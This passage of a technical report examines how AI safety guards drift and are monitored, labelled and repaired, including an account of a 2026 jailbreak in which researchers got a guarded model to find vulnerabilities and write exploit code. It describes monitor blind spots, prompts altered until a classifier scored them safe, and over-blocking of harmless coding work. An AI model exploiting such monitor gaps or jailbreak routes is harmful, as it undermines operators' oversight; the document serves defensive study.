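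$$k(\sigma)=\frac{k_0}{\sqrt{1+c\,\sigma^2}}$$

An AUC of 0.85 means $k_0\approx1.04$. If $\sigma=0.01$ lowers the AUC by the full 5%, then $c\,\sigma^2$ is about 0.42. At $\sigma=0.028$ it is 7.8 times as large, which gives $k\approx0.50$ and an AUC of about 0.69, a serious loss but still far from chance. The researchers derive a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at $\sigma=0.02$ and treat that as the point of failure. In their simplified setting, though, noise of that strength would reverse only about 5% of decisions.

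Sahoo and colleagues also tried two other kinds of drift, and these make the puzzle worse. One adds the same fixed shift to every embedding, and the other rotates all of them. Although $\sigma$ has the same value in each case, the three kinds turn the embeddings by very different angles:

| Simulated drift | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 31° | 77° |
| Same shift for every comment | 1.1° | 8.5° |
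| Rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

But the paper reports that all three reduced the AUC to roughly 0.46–0.52 at the largest magnitude, and that rotation reduced it slightly more than the others.

For the fixed shift, this result conflicts with how the classifier works. If the shift is $\sigma v$ and the classifier's score is $u\cdot z+b$, every score changes by the same amount, $\sigma\,u\cdot v$, so their order stays the same, and AUC depends only on order. Rescaling to length 1 afterwards can alter the order slightly because the lengths differ between comments, but they differ by only about half a percent even at $\sigma=0.15$. A fixed shift could push many comments across the classifier's threshold and ruin its accuracy, but the AUC should have stayed close to its original value. A mistake in how the code processed the altered embeddings might explain the result. The code is public, so a rerun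 could settle the question.

Model size could explain a difference that Sahoo and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Toxic and harmless comments were less well separated in the instruction-tuned model than in the untuned one, but the tuned model is also larger, with 4 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion.

The warning about confidence doesn't depend on any of this, because a classifier can be confident and wrong under many kinds of drift. But the experiment is not good evidence that an ordinary model update makes a probe useless.

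### Probes across real updates

Several 2026 studies have since tested probes before and after actual changes to a model and found much milder effects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families, then tested them on two kinds of successor, an instruction-tuned version and one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy stayed similar on both, whether the prompts resembled those in training or came from an independent set.

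A hostile change to the model did more damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied an old probe to a model that an attacker had compromised by fine-tuning it on a few examples. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 across four depths in the model and three runs of the attack. A baseline that looked only at the words in the prompt reached 0.813, so at its worst the probe was only slightly better than the baseline, though still better than chance.

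Changes to a model's safety training can also disturb the separation between harmful and harmless content in its activations, which a probe relies on. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined 14 model configurations and found that some changes collapse or rotate this separation, while others leave it intact. In the extreme case, developers train the model against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the old probe then stops working, but a new probe still finds the harmful signal, in a direction up to about 90 degrees from the original. An operator who changes a model's safety training should therefore test the probe again, even if the last change did not weaken it.

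Running the old probe on labelled examples directly tests whether it still works on the updated model. This takes little more effort than fitting a new probe and measuring the angle between the old and new directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found this angle to be a poor guide to whether the old probe still worked.

**The threshold can fail before the ranking does.** Suppose a probe's scores for harmless exchanges are bell-shaped with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful ones have mean 5 and the same spread. A threshold of 3.29 wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and misses 4.4% of harmful ones. An update then shifts every score by one point:

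| | False-block rate | Miss rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.05% | 4.4% | 0.9998 |
| All scores one point lower | 0.001% | 24% | 0.9998 |
| All scores one point higher | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.9998 |

When scores fall, the guard misses more than five times as much harm and blocks almost nobody, so no user complains. When scores rise, the service, which handles a million exchanges a day, wrongly blocks about 11,000 of them instead of 500. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUC falls by at least 5 points. The AUC is the same in all three rows, so this rule would not flag the probe in any of them.

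A shifted threshold is easy to correct without harmful examples, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. An operator can run the new model on recent exchanges and move the threshold until the probe flags the same share as before. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reset a threshold this way on 100 harmless prompts, aiming for a false-block rate of 5%, and got between 4% and 9% on new ones. However, resetting the threshold can't repair a probe that now ranks exchanges badly, and it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the probe misses.

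### Watching the guard's scores

If labels are scarce, an operator can at least watch whether the guard's scores still look normal. Leong built a monitor of this kind in June 2026 and has since corrected and rerun the tests. It needs no labels while it runs:

1. Before monitoring begins, it stores a reference set of $w$ scores from ordinary traffic, with $w$ at 100 or 200.
2. As traffic arrives, it keeps a sliding window of the latest $w$ scores. Each new score pushes out the oldest.
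3. After each exchange it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far the scores in the window differ from the reference scores.
4. If the statistic passes a threshold, it raises an alarm.

For any score $x$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$ and $F_w(x)$ the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_w(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\rvert$$

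Take five reference scores, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, and a window that contains 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Score x | Reference share at or below x | Window share at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

The largest gap is 0.6, so $D=0.6$. If the guard blocks at 0.95, its flag rate is still zero in both sets. $D$ changes before the flag rate does because it also depends on scores below the threshold.

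A textbook test allows, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, but this monitor runs a new test after every exchange, on windows that overlap almost completely. Leong therefore sets the alarm threshold by simulation, running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest $D$ in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This accounts for the repeated testing in streams of that length, but a 97th percentile from 50 values depends on only the largest one or two.

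**Delays and false alarms.** Leong ran 800 tests, which combined four guards, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream. In 86.8% of the tests the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream with no change stayed quiet. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger one, but it varied a lot:

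| Guard | Delay, paraphrased harmful prompts | Delay, mixed-language prompts | Delay, public jailbreak prompts | False alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

The false-alarm rates apply to streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million exchanges a day handles 2,000 such streams, so it would get between 40 and 190 false alarms daily. An operator could simulate longer streams to set a stricter threshold, but would then wait longer for real alarms.

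Real traffic is also more varied than the harmless prompts in the main tests. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative mixture reduced it to 2.6%. The reference scores and the blocking threshold should therefore both come from the operator's own traffic.

The short delays come from an abrupt change in which every prompt after the 500th was new. The monitor was much slower when only some of the traffic changed. In a simulation, it needed about 365 prompts to detect a change when 20% of the traffic was new. When 12% was new, it detected the change in only 55% of streams, after an average of 1,421 prompts. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, detected a 4% change after about 930 prompts, but Leong's two tests of its false alarms on mixed traffic gave conflicting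 results. In the service with 20 harmful exchanges per million, a change in 4% of the traffic would involve 2,000 times as many exchanges as all the harmful traffic.

The monitor can raise an alarm even when the guard is working correctly. Most of the new prompts in these tests were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a guard that gave the new prompts high scores, as it should, would set off the alarm. Leong states that the tests measure whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

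Two of the results show how poorly the monitor's detections can match the guard's failures. In one kind of shift, harmful passages sat inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples only harmless text remained, so the guard had no harm to miss, yet the monitor still detected the change. Leong also collected 22 prompts that an attacker had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. DeBERTa was failing on these prompts, but its confident scores looked like those for ordinary traffic, and the monitor failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs.

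### A correction that often fails

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to limit the damage with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible verdicts instead of one. The set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one verdict. Labelled examples determine how large the sets are, so that on similar traffic the correct verdict is in the set about 90% of the time, a percentage called the method's coverage.

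New traffic breaks the guarantee because it does not resemble the labelled examples. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the labelled examples that look most like the new traffic. To find them, the system trains a small classifier to tell labelled examples from new exchanges by their embeddings. A labelled example that the classifier could mistake for a new exchange gets a high weight.

For three of the four guards, this classifier separated old examples from new ones perfectly. No old example looked new, so all of them received the same minimum weight. This is equivalent to no weighting, so the correction had almost no effect. On paraphrased prompts, ShieldGemma's coverage fell from 91.5% to 19%, and the correction raised it by half a point. Coverage for the fourth guard, DeBERTa, fell from 91% to 39.5% on the same prompts, and the correction brought it back to 78.5%.

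Embeddings with thousands of coordinates make perfect separation easy, so Leong compressed them to 32. On the public jailbreak prompts, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. There is no such test for the other kinds of shift. The method also assumes that only the text changes, but in the jailbreak test the correct verdicts changed too, because all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Leong also didn't measure how often the corrected system abstains, and a system can reach high coverage by abstaining on almost everything.

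### Separating harmful change from change in general

*DriftGuard*, published in June 2026, is meant to raise alarms only for changes that matter to safety. Xin and colleagues compare each new batch of comments with a reference batch using five kinds of monitor. One compares the frequencies of short strings of characters to detect broad changes in language. The others measure attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity scores it gives, and the share of all comments that are toxic but that it misses. An alarm from any monitor triggers an update.

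In the first test, a classifier trained on earlier Civil Comments data judged 6,500 comments from 2017. The monitor for broad changes in language reached 0.0775, far below its threshold of 0.30, so it would not have triggered an update on its own. But the share of comments that attacked someone's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.23 points. The monitors for these two shares both triggered an update.

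However, both kinds of monitor that fired depend on labels that people had added to the comments. None of the monitors that work without labels, which track language, uncertainty and predicted toxicity, fired. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models in place of immediate labels, but they didn't test this.

A second test used a classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of comments from Wikipedia-style moderation data. The test applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. This time uncertainty and predicted toxicity rose sharply, so monitors that don't need labels were enough to detect the shift. The language monitor reached 0.28, again just below the 0.30 threshold, which Xin and colleagues describe as an operating choice.

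After an alarm, *DriftGuard* updates the classifier on 800 examples instead of retraining it on everything. Most are toxic comments the classifier probably missed, and the rest are borderline cases and harmless comments it probably flagged. The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on the 2017 comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate.

The larger gain, on DynaHate, came with more false blocks, which the headline figures don't show. The reported misses suggest that about 55% of the DynaHate test comments are toxic. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that the false-block rate rose from about 63% to 71%. Xin and colleagues also gave the updated classifier a new threshold, tuned on DynaHate examples to catch 85% of toxic comments, but left the old classifier's threshold unchanged. The new threshold alone could account for some or most of the gain. On the 2017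 comments, the implied false-block rate stayed near 21%, so the smaller improvement there looks more genuine.

They also compare their chosen examples with 800 random ones, balanced between toxic and harmless. With the chosen examples, the share of toxic comments caught was higher, but so was the share of all comments that were toxic and missed. These results can't both come from the same test set, because catching more of the toxic comments leaves fewer to miss. The two updates must have been tested on different mixes of comments, so the comparison doesn't show that careful selection helped.

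### Estimating when the guard is wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification*, from August 2026, presents a more direct way to monitor for errors. Sandoval and Topcu attach two small classifiers to a guard. Each uses the guard's internal activations to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One checks "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless. If the estimated probability of an error exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

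The checkers learn from labelled examples of the operator's policy, so they can correct a guard trained on a different policy. On one public dataset, they caught 70% of the harmful exchanges that Llama Guard 3 had missed, while the false-block rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. On another, they caught 35% of the missed exchanges, and false blocks fell. Across three guards and two datasets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the misses. To use them, the operator needs access to the guard's activations, which rules out most vendor-run guards.

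The same estimates can reveal drift. If the checkers are well calibrated, the average of their estimates equals the guard's error rate. When 1,000 "safe" verdicts have an average error probability of 2%, about 20 of them should be wrong. But a checker calibrated on last month's traffic may be miscalibrated on this month's, so the estimate is least trustworthy when the traffic has changed, which is when the operator needs it.

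The monitor therefore counts the verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50%, and separately those below 95%, and looks for a sustained rise instead of relying on the average. Each exchange adds to or subtracts from a running total. Suppose 2% of verdicts normally fall below a cutoff and the operator wants to detect a rise to 4%. A verdict below the cutoff adds $\ln(0.04/0.02)\approx0.69$, and any other verdict subtracts about 0.02. At a rate of 2%, the total tends to fall, and the monitor resets it to zero whenever it goes negative. At 4%, it tends to rise until it passes the alarm threshold, which Sandoval and Topcu set by replaying 4,000 streams of unchanged traffic.

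**The repair loop.** An alarm starts a fixed procedure:

1. The operator labels 300 exchanges drawn from the current mixture of traffic. Some retrain the checkers and the others recalibrate them.
2. A separate set of 300 labelled exchanges tests the result. The repair passes if the system catches nearly as much harm as before the drift and blocks little more harmless content, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each.
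3. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 exchanges and tries again, up to four attempts.
4. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the guard itself.
5. After a successful repair, the current traffic becomes the monitor's new reference.

Sandoval and Topcu tested drift detection on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, that were new to the checkers. Each test began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges. Over the next 19,000, the new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30%. They ran each category ten times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had passed since the category was introduced, and roughly 420 of them belonged to it.

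On unchanged traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams. A service with a million exchanges a day would process about 53 streams of that length, so it would get around eight false alarms daily. If each alarm led to 600 labels, reviewers would have to read nearly 5,000 exchanges a day unnecessarily. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the guard's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, at 13.4% of traffic, but had no false alarms in the same 90 streams. For detection alone, the simpler monitor is probably the better choice.

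The repair loop succeeded in 79 of 100 trials, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, it succeeded in 87 trials.

Many of the repairs that "succeeded" brought little or no improvement. The share of harm caught rose after 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same after 27 and fell after 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Many of those systems must have been close to the standard before the repair. The test sets were also small. One had 47 harmful exchanges among its 300, so each changed the share caught by 2.1 points, and two or three could decide whether a repair passed. When Sandoval and Topcu retested a comparable repair for one failed trial on 2,820 exchanges, it passed.

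After one round of fine-tuning, the guard caught 6.3 points more harm, but its false-block rate rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Retrained checkers then brought that rate down to about 3%. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* gives a reason to leave fine-tuning for last. The refusal rate of Granite Guardian, a guard model, fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data.

Repeated repairs also make the monitor less sensitive, because each one adds the latest campaign to what counts as normal. After four repairs in the longest sequence, more than half of the reference mixture was attack material. The fifth campaign, fraud, then raised no alarm, so no labelling followed and there was no way to find out whether the guard was missing it.

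All ten campaigns were in English, came from the categories of an existing dataset, and ran one at a time on a fixed schedule. Drift in a live service may be slower, mixed with other changes, or directed by someone trying to avoid the alarm.

### How many fresh labels a monitor needs

A monitor without labels can detect that traffic or scores have changed, but it can't establish whether the guard is still right. For example, if two services have identical traffic and guards, and one changes its policy overnight, that service's guard is now wrong more often. The texts and scores are still the same in both services, so any monitor that reads only those must give the same result for both.

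What the operator has to label depends on the kind of change:

| What changed | What the operator can reuse | What needs new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The guarded model | old exchanges with their labels, run through the new model | a sample of the new model's own answers |
| How often harm occurs | the measured miss and false-block rates | a sample of flags, to estimate the new rate |
| What counts as harm | old exchanges | the exchanges that the altered rule might affect |
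| What users ask | old exchanges, for the old subjects | new exchanges, including harmful ones |

New subjects take the most work to handle and a model update takes the least, because the correct verdict on an old text stays the same whichever model reads it.

Misses take the most labelling, because only harmful exchanges can reveal them. To measure a miss rate $m$ to within $h$ either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

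$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,m(1-m)}{h^2}$$

of them. For a miss rate of 5% and a margin of 2.5 points, $n$ is about 290. For a miss rate near 20% and a margin of 5 points, the tolerance in the repair loop, it is about 250. With only 47 harmful exchanges the margin is 11 points, which explains why the loop's verdicts were so unstable. So 300 to 600 labels after an alarm may be enough to refit a small checker, but an operator who wants to know whether the repair worked needs around 250 to 300 harmful examples in the test set alone.

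If 20 exchanges per million are harmful, operators would need a random sample of about 14.5 million exchanges to get 290 harmful ones. They have to look where harmful exchanges are more common, such as among those that a second monitor flags, or ask specialists to write new examples about the new subject. The result then applies to the kinds of harm that the monitor found or the specialists imagined.

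A language model can do some of the labelling. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of exchanges. Its labels are useful for retraining, but a model that disagrees with people on 7% or 8% of exchanges can't reliably confirm that a miss rate has stayed at 5%. People should therefore label at least the test set.

Operators can't rely on alarms alone to decide when to label, because a guard that is wrong with high confidence may never trigger one. They also need to label a sample at regular intervals. Because they know the dates of their own policy changes and model updates, they can schedule labelling for those days instead of waiting for an alarm.

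## Repairing a guard after a failure

Retraining a guard to catch one attack can change its verdicts on unrelated exchanges, because the same weights score every exchange. In ordinary code, by contrast, a programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the program as it was.

An invented guard with only three parameters shows how this happens. For each exchange, it rates from 0 to 1 how closely the wording resembles an attack ($a$) and how much the content concerns software flaws ($f$). It blocks the exchange if the score $s=4a+f-3$ is above zero. After someone reports an attack that got through, the team retrains the guard on that attack and some new harmless examples, and the formula becomes $s=4a+3f-3.5$.

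| Exchange | a | f | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | 0.20 | 1 | −1.2, passes | +0.3, blocked |
| Routine debugging request | 0.15 | 1 | −1.4, passes | +0.1, blocked |
| Older, unrelated attack | 0.80 | 0 | +0.2, blocked | −0.3, passes |

The repair catches the reported attack, but it also blocks a routine debugging request, because the request's measurements are nearly the same as the attack's, and it lets through an older attack that the guard used to stop. A team that tests only the reported attack will miss both errors. Lowering the threshold to −1.3 instead would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have blocked every harmless exchange that scores between −1.3 and 0.

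Anthropic measured a real trade-off of this kind for its May 2025 safeguards report, which is now mainly of historical interest. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. It used a language model to write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on these variations, and tested it on the later half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
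| Misses: later attacks that succeeded | 11% | 0.53% |
| False blocks: graduate-level biology questions | 17.9% | 21.5% |

Misses fell by a factor of about 20, while false blocks on these questions rose by a fifth, or 3.6 percentage points. If questions of this kind made up 2% of the exchanges on a service that handles a million a day, that rise would mean 720 more wrong blocks a day, compared with about 500 in total for the guard in the earlier example. Anthropic believed that more harmless examples from advanced biology could probably reverse the rise. The drop in misses may be overstated because it was measured on a fixed set of attacks.

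### From report to release

A full repair has eight steps:

1. **Report.** A user, a researcher or a monitor supplies the exchange that went wrong, with its date and the product involved.
2. **Reproduction.** Engineers repeat it with the same versions of the guard, the model and the application. If a technique works 10% of the time, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work once. They also find out whether the fault lies in the policy, the classifier or the integration.
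3. **Judgement of severity.** Someone decides how much harm the weakness allows and how soon.
4. **Temporary block.** A narrow rule, a lower threshold or a weaker model for the whole subject limits the harm until a better repair is ready. Such measures are blunt, so each needs an end date.
5. **Retraining.** Developers add variations on the attack, together with harmless requests that resemble it.
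6. **Regression test.** Engineers check that the new version still does what the old one did well.
7. **Release.** The new version goes live, preferably in stages.
8. **Search of past traffic.** The team runs the repaired guard over stored exchanges to learn whether anyone used the weakness earlier.

The order can change. If a quick search of past traffic finds that people are already using the weakness, the team should judge it more severe.

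**Getting the report.** In May 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that got help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company calculated that a skilled tester who spent 50 hours finding a top-rated jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report narrow weaknesses, and Anthropic described the weakness that mattered most in June 2026 as narrow.

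Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It pays nothing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected companies. The same article reports that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

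Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging the severity of a jailbreak. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer. Breadth is the number of distinct harmful tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and how many retries an attack needs, and discoverability on how easily someone can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is widely available online but yields only what a search engine would give scores high on discoverability and low on capability gain.

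Anthropic drafted the criteria for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because the industry had no agreed way to describe severity. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Because the system is still a proposal, an operator can't yet assume that two companies would give the same jailbreak the same score.

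Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that retraining a guard on variations of a reported attack, written by a language model, helps more against similar attacks than dissimilar ones. The regression test should therefore include rewordings of the reported attack that were held out of the training data, the collection of older attacks, and the harmless requests most like the reported attack.

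Comparing the old and new guards' verdicts on the same ordinary traffic can reveal side effects that don't show up in the total number of flags. Suppose the old guard flags 500 exchanges in a million, the new one flags 700, and 450 of these are flagged by both. The total has risen by 200, but 300 verdicts have changed, with 250 exchanges newly flagged and 50 no longer flagged. People can read all 300 in a day or two. The 50 matter most, because each is either a false alarm that the new guard corrected or a harmful exchange that it now misses.

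An operator can run a repaired guard over past traffic only if that traffic was stored. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for all Fable 5 traffic at launch, partly so that it could investigate new jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a different arrangement for businesses, which will store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. This gives customers more privacy, but Anthropic can't recheck exchanges that nobody stored.

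### Claude Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's launch post describes classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fired, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

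Anthropic had tested these safeguards heavily. An external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first. Fewer than 5% of early sessions involved a fallback to Opus.

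Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*, Amazon's chief executive telephoned senior officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Amazon took its report to the Commerce Department instead of directly to Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). If so, Anthropic wasn't the first to receive the report it needed to begin a repair.

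On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. The government had given it only verbal evidence, according to the text reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026).

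Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that this review came before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from their tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports.

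As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension.

### A serious gap or a disputed boundary?

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes a serious failure. Researchers at several companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. By this account, a guard backed by thousands of hours of testing failed within days, on a model that, unguarded, was exceptionally good at attacking software.

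Anthropic believes the researchers got only routine defensive help. When it gave the same task to weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Under the proposed severity criteria, the capability gain was close to zero. Anthropic says the technique had reached only its "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

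The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these results gave an attacker little, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Easy vulnerabilities aren't enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, and someone using the same technique on harder software might have got help that only Fable 5 could give. To test that, Anthropic would have to apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities but doesn't describe such a test.

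The company's description of its policy also complicates the claim about the safety margin. The company lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous activity, which the classifiers should block, and says the safety margin covers more innocent activities. Under the written policy, then, the guard failed to block something it should have blocked, even if the failure caused no harm.

Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions, and since September 2026 it has allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software, though it still sends requests to write exploits to its Opus models. This supports the view that the first part of what Amazon's researchers obtained was acceptable all along. Fable 5.1 would still not be allowed to produce the single exploit demonstration.

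The change also makes the later improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards now intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous safeguards on Fable 5 did. Some of that reduction comes from permitting what the old policy blocked, and some from a more precise classifier. If the comparison is with the classifier from the June repair, some of the reduction may only undo the false blocks that repair added. Anthropic doesn't separate these effects, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much the classifier has improved.

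### What 99% covers

The figure of over 99% applies to one technique, which the developers trained the classifier to recognise. A score on familiar prompts does not show whether a different technique would succeed every time.

Even for the known technique, a small remaining chance of success can add up over repeated attempts. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few attempts that do get through may produce information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts the test included, or whether testers revised their prompts after each block.

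A test of other techniques appeared on 29 July in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

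With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate for attacks assembled the same way is probably below 0.3%. That is encouraging for Fable 5, but FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it uses only public techniques. The definition would also exclude a narrow jailbreak like the one Anthropic describes in June, so a guard could pass this test and still have that weakness, just as Fable 5's guard passed the bounty before launch.

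### What users were told

Accounts of Fable 5 differ on whether users knew when they were getting a weaker answer. They are about different safeguards, one of which Anthropic changed within days.

Anthropic promised in the launch post to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying. A fourth set of safeguards covered requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic explained that these would not be visible and would not switch to another model (quoted in Willison, 2026). They would instead make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

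Anthropic reversed this after complaints. Its developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time and that the API would return a reason (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). An 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the earlier text described an initial version. When the model returned in July, Anthropic again said it would notify users of blocked requests and send those requests to Opus 4.8. The fallback for biology requests has since changed to Opus 5.

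Hidden interventions make repair harder because users can't report a false block they don't know about. A programmer who gets a poor answer may blame the model, rephrase the question or give up. If the fallback is visible, the programmer can click a thumbs-down button or file an appeal, which ClaudeDevs says helps Anthropic tune the classifiers. Visible blocks also help attackers, who learn that they need to try something else, but an operator can reduce this problem by watching for accounts that trigger many blocks in a row.

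### How long a repair takes

In 2025, Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, but putting it into production sometimes took days more. The reported times for complete repairs are much longer:

| Repair | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Adjusting a classifier (plan, May 2025) | often 1 to 10 days |
| Building a new kind of defence (plan, May 2025) | weeks to months |
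| Fable 5's cyber classifier (June 2026) | at most 18 days from the order to the end of the controls |
| Fable 5's biology classifier (August 2026) | several weeks |

The 18 days include negotiations and government testing as well as engineering. The biology repair time includes rewriting the policy. An integration fault can be quicker to repair, as the incident with the contractors' access key showed, because closing a route requires no new training data.

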